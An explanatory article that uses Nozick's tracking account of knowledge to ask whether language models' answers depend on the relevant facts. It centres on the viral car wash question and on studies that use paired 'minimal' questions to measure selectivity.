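# Do language models reason in a way that tracks the world? What their factual errors show

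## What it means for an answer to track the world

A language model is a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) trained to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. Language models have an oddly uneven record on physical questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports that the best system tested got the final answer right on 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Yet *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that most language models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there. The two findings concern different models, but these are the same kind of system, and a person who could solve the physics problems would be very unlikely to get the car wash question wrong.

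The answers alone fit two explanations of the physics result and the car wash error. The models may have no grasp of the physical world, in which case the physics result is recall on a large scale. Or they may have some grasp of it, and the car wash error is the kind of slip people make with trick questions. To choose between these explanations, we need some idea of how a model arrives at an answer and what it would mean for that answer to depend on the facts.

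### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, training lowers the quantity

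$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the total; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence that people often write earns a high probability, and a true one that nobody writes earns a low one.

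To produce an answer, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

A network with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then on feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the result, so the feedback can be based on whether the answer is correct. Human preference is a less direct guide to correctness. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) point out in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that training on human ratings can amplify the raters' biases.

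Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model still produces one token at a time, but each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. If it has written "there is no air on the Moon", for example, it computes its answer from text that includes that statement. This helps with problems that need several steps, but it can also carry an early mistake forward, since the steps are themselves predictions.

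Good wording is weak evidence that a sentence is true. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory may report this from a calibrated instrument, with logs and reference standards that would expose an error. A model working from text alone may produce the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure would have been different if the amount of lead had been different.

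Training on text has some connection with truth, because people wrote much of that text after measuring things, arguing about them and correcting one another. A network trained on it can learn what they found. A network that has learned some physics can also predict the next line of a worked physics solution more easily, so training pushes it toward learning physics. Whether a given network has learned any must be tested, because the training objective does not guarantee it.

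### Four ways to get the same question right

In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather together on the Moon, and they landed at the same moment. A model asked which lands first when an astronaut on the Moon drops both from the same height could reach the right answer, "neither", in several ways.

The model could use recall, which means giving an answer because that answer, or a close match, was in its training text. Accounts of Scott's demonstration are easy to find, and a model could repeat the result they report without any reasoning about physics.

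A model could use a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answer in most familiar cases without using the fact that makes it right. Textbook questions about two falling objects of different weight very often have the answer "at the same time", because they are meant to correct the intuition that heavy things fall faster. A model that gives this answer to every such question will be right about objects dropped on the Moon without using the fact that the Moon has no air.

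Song and colleagues describe reasoning as drawing conclusions from available knowledge. In this case, the Moon has practically no air, so gravity is the only force that matters. A body of mass $m$ feels a force $mg$ and accelerates at $mg/m = g$, whatever its mass. Both objects therefore fall from a height $h$ in the same time, $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, which is about 1.4 seconds for a drop of 1.6 metres in lunar gravity. Without the premise about air, this conclusion does not follow.

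Or the system could have a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which it uses to produce its answers. For the Moon question, the network would represent the two objects, their heights and speeds, and their surroundings, and simulate the fall until the objects land. Someone who pictures the drop and sees the two objects land together is doing something similar, without using an equation.

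Researchers use the term "world model" in narrower and wider senses. The survey *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) formally defines it as a learned function that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and gives probabilities for the next state, the agent's next observation and its reward. This definition comes from work on agents that learn by acting. In the wider sense, a world model is a simulator that can also run "what if" cases, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a chatbot understands the world. Zidan and colleagues hold that language models generally lack persistent representations of the state of the world. Because this claim is about what training puts inside these networks, it needs evidence from the networks.

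The routes also mix. Someone who reasons about the Moon has to recall that it has no air, and a world model may supply the steps of verbal reasoning. To judge an answer, we need to know which facts it depends on. We can't learn this from a single right answer, so we have to change the question slightly. If the astronaut drops the hammer and feather inside a sealed dome on the Moon, with air at Earth's normal pressure, the hammer lands first because air resistance slows the feather. Recalling Scott's demonstration or using the textbook shortcut would still give the wrong answer, "neither".

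### Nozick's tracking conditions

Philosophers had already met this problem in people. A belief can be true by luck, and most of them deny that a lucky true belief is knowledge. Robert Nozick offered an account of the difference in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*; an abridged version of the chapter is Nozick (1988), *Knowledge and Scepticism*. On this account a person S knows a proposition p when four things hold:

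1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. Were p false, S would not believe it.
4. Were p true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe it.

A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. Both conditions concern only what would happen in situations close to the actual one.

The third condition rules out one kind of lucky true belief. Suppose you have excellent evidence that a colleague in your office owns a Ford. He doesn't, but a stranger in the same office does. Your belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported, but it is true by luck, because you would have believed it even if the stranger hadn't owned a Ford either. The fourth condition rules out a different kind of luck. Suppose newspapers correctly report that a dictator is dead, and later editions falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing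 the truth. If he had seen them, he would have stopped believing it, like everyone else.

Models can go wrong in both ways. The textbook shortcut resembles the belief about the Ford, since the answer would be the same if the fact were different. In the other failure, the answer changes even though the fact has not. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answers Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

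### From beliefs to answers

A test of this replaces the belief with an answer and the nearby situation with a nearby question. The tester picks a question, identifies the fact that decides it, and changes only that fact so that a different answer becomes correct. The tester also writes versions that keep the fact but change details that should not matter, such as the astronaut's name or the order in which the question mentions the hammer and the feather. The tester then asks the model every version several times, because a single sampled answer may be a fluke. The answer tracks the fact to the extent that it changes when the fact changes and stays the same when only the other details do.

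The test requires the model to give the new correct answer. Nozick's third condition is weaker, since it requires only that the believer give up the old belief. A model could meet that condition by responding to the dome with nonsense, which would not show that it understood air resistance.

The change also has to be one that could reach the model. Reynolds observes that once training ends, a new change in the world cannot affect the output of a system that works from text alone. If Germany moved its capital tomorrow, such a model would still output "Berlin", however well it had learned the facts as they stood during training. A fair test puts the changed fact in the question or somewhere the model can look it up.

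Whether an answer tracks the world also depends on which questions count as nearby. In a well-known example, a driver sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, in a region that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché imitations. On Nozick's account he does not know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of an imitation. If the imitations stood in another country, he might well know, even though his eyesight would be no different. Someone who writes test questions for a model is similarly choosing which cases count as nearby. Failure on a contrived question can reveal a lot about how the model produces its answers but little about how often its users will get a wrong one.

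The test leaves open whether a model believes anything. One school of philosophers would say it does if treating it as a rational holder of beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned that idea into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions on each case. They used some of a model's responses to infer its degree of belief in each case, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the other responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

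That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do, at least on yes-or-no matters of this kind. It is not evidence that the beliefs are true, since a model with a consistent false belief would be just as predictable. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs shift as a model writes out its reasoning, so it is not obvious at which point a tester should assess them. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the definition, and when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

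Nozick's account has well-known problems, and several of them bear on how to test models. He raised one himself. A grandmother sees her grandson looking well and believes that he is. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet surely she knows he is well. Marc Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* recounts Nozick's reply, which is that the method must be held fixed. If the boy had been ill and she had looked at him, she would not have believed he was well. A model also has more than one method, since it can answer at once, reason in writing first, or search the web. If the method changes between two versions of a question, comparing the answers reveals little about any of these methods.

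Another objection is that the third condition looks too strict. If you left a glass of ice cubes on a patio for four hours in 95-degree heat, you know they have melted. But you would still believe this if someone had moved the glass to the fridge without your knowledge and the ice hadn't melted. The equivalent for a model would be an edit that the question gives no sign of, and it would be absurd to mark the model down for missing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a case about near misses, in which Smith sees that Jones, who is six foot ten, is at least six feet tall. Smith might have thought so even if Jones had been half an inch under six feet, but that hardly shows that Smith is ignorant about the real Jones. The edited fact should therefore be far from the borderline, so a dome with a faint trace of air would be a poor test.

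A deeper objection is that you can track one proposition without tracking what follows from it. Saul Kripke imagined a countryside where the fake barns are never red. If you look at a red barn there, you track "that is a red barn" but not "that is a barn". Partly for such reasons, many philosophers prefer a different condition called safety, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. These are mostly objections to tracking as a definition of knowledge, and a test of what an answer depends on doesn't need that definition. Kripke's example is still a reason not to assume that success on one question extends to everything the answer implies.

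### Shortcuts behind right answers, knowledge behind wrong ones

A model may get one question right by using a shortcut, and a pair of questions right by using a better shortcut. Suppose a model answers "neither" for the open Moon and "the hammer" for the dome. It might represent what air does to a falling feather, or it might follow a rule that any mention of air goes with "the hammer". A third version, in which the crew has pumped all the air out of the dome, would distinguish these two possibilities. Li and colleagues use their own paired questions to test whether the answer tracks the deciding condition, and they leave open how the model computes it. Each further edit rules out some shortcuts, but no finite set of edits rules out all of them.

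Wrong answers need the same care, because a system can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Someone who has watched the film of Scott's demonstration many times may well say "neither" about the dome before thinking about it, yet the same person would say "of course" if asked whether feathers drift in an ordinary room. A model's error could also come from an unlucky sample, from a famous example that closely resembles the question, or from answering before writing any reasoning. If a model answers "neither" about the dome but explains air resistance correctly when asked about a feather in a kitchen, its error was not due to ignorance of how air affects a falling feather.

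## The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, Kévin (@knowmadd), a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question he had asked four chat assistants. It began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the assistants were Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four recommended walking. The post soon reached the programmers' forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

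The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the answer. The wrong answers are mostly about the stated distance of 50 metres. They favour walking because it takes less than a minute, saves fuel, avoids a cold start and provides a little exercise, which would be good reasons for almost any other trip of that length.

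### Opper's test of 53 models

Four days after the post, the company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich put the question to each model with no further instructions, and the model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasons. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose "drive" all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose "drive" on some runs, and 33 never did.

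Opper sells companies access to AI models, and its write-up recommends giving models more context, which Opper's product does. That is a reason to be wary of the advice. The counts are easier to trust because Opper released the data from every run.

Some of the right answers were accidental, as the written reasons show. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Its first answer was correct, though it did not depend on where the car had to be.

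Some of the wrong answers mentioned driving the car into the car wash, which should have ruled out walking there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, though the car would still be at home. These errors are hard to explain by ignorance of what happens at a car wash.

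Many people replied to the original post that humans would fail too. Opper had the data company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Over ten runs, seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven out of ten. But the human figure is the share of people who got the question right once, whereas GPT-5's is the share of runs on which a single model did. A person who has realized that the car has to be there will presumably keep answering "drive", but GPT-5 explained this on some runs and wrote about fuel efficiency on others. Still, more than a quarter of the people chose "walk", and nobody would conclude that they don't know what a car wash is.

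### Whether the wording is to blame

Other critics blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The objection has some force, because the question leaves out where the car is, and people do sometimes walk to a car wash to check the queue or buy a gift card. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, thinks the question tests whether a model can infer what its user wants. A model could avoid the error by asking for clarification, but she thinks users would soon tire of one that always asked.

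Most of the wrong answers assume that the user wants a clean car and then compare travel times. If ambiguity were the main cause, we would expect them to adopt some other reading of the question, such as that the car is already at the car wash. Jo also removed the ambiguity in one version of the experiment by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the instructions that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none of 20 without these facts. So the missing information may explain some of the failures, but most of them remained after Jo supplied it.

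When the model got the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that this is a leading question, but the hint would have been useless to a system that had learned nothing about car washes.

### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues measured how much the distance and the hidden constraint each contribute to the answer. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because this let them read off the exact probability of each answer. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after the question, as if the model were about to give its verdict, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

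$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and at −2.4, "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question. Their averages ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and at the top of that range "walk" is about a million times as likely as "drive". Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

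Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. "Drive" is the right answer at every distance. As a control, they asked about going out for coffee at the same distances. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

If the need to bring the car alone determined the answer, distance would be irrelevant, and the score for the car wash would stay at the same negative value from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score for the coffee shop would still fall from positive to negative as the trip got longer.

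Now suppose that the need to bring the car is just one consideration, which the model weighs against the shortness of the trip. The car wash curve would then slope downwards like the coffee curve, but at a lower level:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a negative number that stays roughly the same at every distance.

None of the seven models produced the flat line. For each model, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) and was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1. The table gives the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

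| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

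Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away but driving when it was two kilometres away. The car has to be at the car wash in both cases, so something other than that requirement must have changed the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving on all six phrasings, so anyone who tested it only on the car wash question would conclude that it understood the problem. But its curve slopes too. It barely favours walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of +0.9, and subtracting about 2.5 from that leaves it below zero at every distance. The model gets the car wash right because its preference for walking is weak in general. Its success is also fragile. In Opper's test, which used different wording and included a field for reasons, it chose "drive" on only one run in ten.

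The curves show that the constraint affects the answer in all seven models, but in six of them a short distance affects it more. A shift of −2.0 cuts the odds of "walk" to about a seventh, and one of −10.1 divides them by more than 20,000. When Li and colleagues asked six of the models about getting a heavy purchase home, four favoured the workable option at every distance tested, though their scores varied with distance. By the previous section's standard, these models' answers track the constraint only in part, and whether that is enough to produce the correct answer depends on how strongly the rest of the question favours the wrong one.

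The evidence for this simple sum is weaker than the evidence against the flat line. Any two curves that fall with distance will be correlated, so a correlation of 0.9 is a weak test. The gap is also not always constant. For Qwen3-8B, it averages 4.9 but is 8.8 at 10 metres. Six of the car wash curves cross from "walk" to "drive", which is more telling because they could not do so if the constraint decided the answer. The method is also limited because it scores a verdict before the model has written any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, but it probably would not after working out how long the walk would take.

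Li and colleagues studied only the models' inputs and outputs, while *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examines their internal activity. It uses a linear probe, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from that activity, to check whether the activity indicates that a constraint applies. It also copies internal activity from a run on a prompt that states the constraint into a run on one that doesn't, to see whether this restores the right answer. It concludes that the models represent the constraint but don't use it when choosing an answer. That would fit the answers in Opper's test that mentioned the need to bring the car but still recommended walking.

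### Boats, rental cars and slotted spoons

Language models clearly make this kind of error on other questions too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions in 20 categories. One question in the "implicit physical constraint" category asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs the repair. The models averaged 40% in this category, which tied for the lowest of the 20, and 66.6% on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored zero in the category, so the other six must have averaged about 53%. These category averages are rough because each category has only five questions.

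Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute such errors to what they call salience bias, in which conspicuous details, especially numbers, draw a model into a calculation and it overlooks something the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The questions also include prices, times and distances, with about six numbers per question on average. Unlike the car wash question, which has a workable answer, these questions require the model to object that the plan is impossible and not help with it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%.

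Wu and colleagues kept the questions that had already made a strong model fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Comparisons within the set are more informative. Models did worse on questions with more numbers across all four types of impossible plan in the benchmark. Many responses pointed out the problem early and then carried out the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the questions and properly declined on only 27.1%.

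Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took responses in which four models had pointed out the problem but complied anyway, and asked those models about the bare fact, without the errand. More than 90% of the new answers were right. The conclusion seems correct for these cases, but the result is unsurprising because the models had already mentioned the problem. They did not test the responses that never mentioned it, which made up 31.1% of all responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and 60.0% from Doubao-Seed-2.0. In some of those, the model may well have lacked the knowledge.

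### Stating the goal before answering

If a model has the fact but doesn't use it, changing the instructions might be enough to make it do so. Jo's first study tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials for each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made its answers slower but no better. Jo then added the STAR framework, which people use to prepare for job interviews and which required the model to write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. The model then recommended driving in 85% of trials, compared with 30% when Jo instead supplied the facts about the user and her parked Honda. With both STAR and the facts, it recommended driving in 95% of trials.

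The line headed "Task" appears to make the difference. Jo found that this line was mainly about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the task is to move the car, "drive" follows easily, even though the model has received no new information.

This improvement depended heavily on the surrounding instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR instructions alone, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all of a further 100. When Jo placed the same STAR steps inside more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

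Jo's explanation is that other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model to answer before it has reasoned. In a separate manual test, one response began "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending that the user drive. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from others. The long prompt also casts the model as a candidate in a job interview and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, and Jo did not test moving the answer to the end with everything else unchanged. Both studies used one question and one family of models. They also don't show whether STAR helps a model use the constraint or just makes it more likely to say "drive", because Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer.

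### Results since spring 2026

Most of the newer models in a later poll still gave the wrong answer. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. The poll is undated, but it includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 recommended driving, while Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 recommended walking. Opus 4.7 said that for an automatic car wash "you obviously need to drive the car *through* it", but it advised walking to a self-service bay, where the car is needed just as much. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, got the question right. Some of these results will be flukes, because the poll records only one response per model. It also leaves out the models released in autumn 2026, so it may understate how well the best current systems do.

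Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says in IBM's article that the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. The Grok models fit this. Grok 4.20 answered "drive" with reasoning on and "walk" with it off, and in Opper's February test Grok-4-1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it. Other results from Opper's test don't fit. Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of ten runs and Sonar Reasoning Pro in none, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time. On BrainBench, Tang found that extended reasoning added only about three percentage points overall. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention the car, but it can also produce more arguments for walking.

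The question is also becoming less useful as a test, because models may already have access to discussions of it. The 22 wrong answers in the poll show that Danilevsky went too far in saying that it no longer works, since it has been on Reddit and "it's been learned". But Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can draw on web pages, identified the question in that poll as the "car wash test" and cited sources about it. In another poll by Opper, one response supported driving partly because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test". A model trained on text from after February 2026 could likewise give the right answer from recall.

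New questions with the same structure partly avoid this problem. In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten models on 16 such questions, including one about having new tyres fitted across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, as they had on the car wash question in Opper's poll, so their success in the poll was probably not just recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 had both recommended walking in the poll. On the new questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 96% of samples and GPT-5.4 in 47%.

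## Paired questions that test whether the hidden fact matters

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 new questions correctly, but in each one the errand would fail unless the person brought the car or some other object. A model that always chose the more laborious option would also have scored 16 out of 16, without considering whether the errand required it. A general leaning towards safe recommendations is also enough to get the car wash question right, because driving at worst wastes a little fuel.

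A tester can check whether the car affects the model's answer by also asking about an errand that doesn't need one. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at a car wash 50 metres away should walk. A model that takes the car's role into account will answer "drive" to the original question and "walk" to this one, while a model with a fixed preference will give the same answer to both.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

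Li and colleagues score models on such pairs. They call the version in which the constraint applies Active and the version without it Removed. Let $p_A$ be the share of a model's responses to Active questions that respect the constraint. Let $p_R$ be the share of its responses to Removed questions that give that same answer, which is now the wrong one. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

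A test with only questions like the car wash one measures just $p_A$, which is ordinary accuracy. $p_R$ is the false-alarm rate. A model whose answers ignore the constraint has a selectivity of zero, whichever option it prefers. Medical statisticians use selectivity, which they call Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests, because a test that comes back positive for everyone catches every case of the disease without distinguishing the sick from the healthy.

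Balanced accuracy puts the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of question:

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

The table compares three imaginary models with GPT-5.4, using its results on the paired questions that Li and colleagues published in 2026.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
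| Always drives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect tracker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 |

Ordinary accuracy gives full marks to the model that always drives and none to the model that always walks, although neither pays any attention to the errand. The size of this distortion follows from the definitions:

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_A + p_R - 1}{2}$$

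Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates performance on the pairs whenever $p_A + p_R$ is greater than 1, which means that the model raises false alarms ($p_R$) more often than it misses real constraints ($1 - p_A$). GPT-5.4 misses about 8% of the constraints that apply and acts on about 31% of those that don't, so its accuracy of 92% overstates its performance on the pairs by half the difference, or about 11 percentage points.

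### Contrast sets and minimal pairs

Researchers used this method on language systems well before people asked chatbots the car wash question. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses gaps in test data that let systems succeed with simple rules. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, a system must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. The word "cat" hardly ever appears in pairs where it does, so a system can do well on pairs containing "cat" by always answering no.

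As a remedy, Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually ones that change the right answer. One item pairs photographs of dogs with a true sentence saying that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face each other in one picture. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a system counts as consistent only if it gets every item in the set right. The team built contrast sets for ten existing tests, and performance fell by as much as 25% compared with the original items.

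Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model uses a wrong rule, but passing the test doesn't prove that the model uses the right one. They also advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, since this tailors the test to that model's weaknesses.

Linguists call two sentences that differ in one respect a minimal pair. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) applies the idea to basic facts about space, objects and people. For example, the sentence "The piano is left of Ali" stays the same while one word in the sentence before it changes, such as "left" to "right", and that change determines whether the piano sentence is plausible. A model can't score well by rating how likely each sentence sounds on its own, because the same sentence is plausible after one context and implausible after the other.

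### The 500 prompts of the Heuristic Override Benchmark

Li and colleagues first built a broad collection, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It contains 142 scenarios with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites without one. The remaining prompts vary the strength of the misleading detail, vary how openly the prompt mentions the constraint, or serve as controls. The constraints are of five kinds:

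- presence: an object has to be at the destination, as at the car wash
- capability: the proposed means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot
- validity: a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre
- scope: the business doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station
- procedure: a step or a time window is missing, such as a shop that has already closed

Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. When the constraint applied, they were right in 61.5% of responses on presence and in 82% to 93% on the other four kinds. The car wash question, which began on social media, is a presence question. The models also differed most on presence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, though Llama 4 Scout scored above 90% on validity and scope.

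Across 19 scenarios, each with three versions of the misleading detail, average accuracy rose from 70.0% when the detail was strong to 76.1% when moderate and 84.3% when weak. This agrees with the distance sweep, in which models began to choose driving as the car wash got further away.

HOB is less useful for measuring selectivity because its rewrites change too much. In one scenario, a person needs a clean car before a road trip tomorrow. In the rewrite, the person is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. A model could respond to the road trip or the birthday without considering where the car has to be. When Li and colleagues checked 100 of these pairs, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4% met the similarity standard they later adopted. They now use HOB only as evidence that the problem is widespread.

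### One hundred pairs that differ in one fact

Li and colleagues then wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which a single edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in the Active version and a lamp in the Removed version, because most people can carry a lamp home on foot but not a couch. The goal, the two options and the format stay the same. The two versions of a pair differ in length by at most two words. The constraint-respecting option comes first in 43 pairs and second in 57, so always picking the first option would help a model little.

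Li and colleagues recruited 22 annotators to decide the right answers. Five of them answered each version of a scenario without seeing the other version. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five preferred one action in the Active version and at least four preferred the other in the Removed version. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. This process removed some plausible-looking scenarios. One relied on the false assumption that household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool, and another on the assumption that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, though many do.

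Li and colleagues also preregistered the study. Before collecting the models' answers, they recorded which measures and comparisons they would report and froze the analysis code. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They logged five later amendments, none of which changed the main measures after the results came in. In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times.

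| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human annotators | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
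| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

For all ten models, $p_A + p_R$ is greater than 1, so ordinary accuracy overstates their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. It also ranks them in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6 is first by ordinary accuracy, with no errors on the Active questions, but fourth by selectivity, because it also chose the constraint-respecting action in 18% of its responses to the Removed questions. DeepSeek R1 is fifth by ordinary accuracy but second by selectivity.

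If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its selectivity $S$ would be the share of pairs on which it switched answers in the right direction minus the share on which it switched in the wrong direction. Based on each model's most frequent answers, GPT-5.4 switched correctly on 63 pairs, respected the constraint in both versions of 29, and ignored it in both versions of 8. Llama 4 Scout was the only model to switch in the wrong direction, which it did on one pair.

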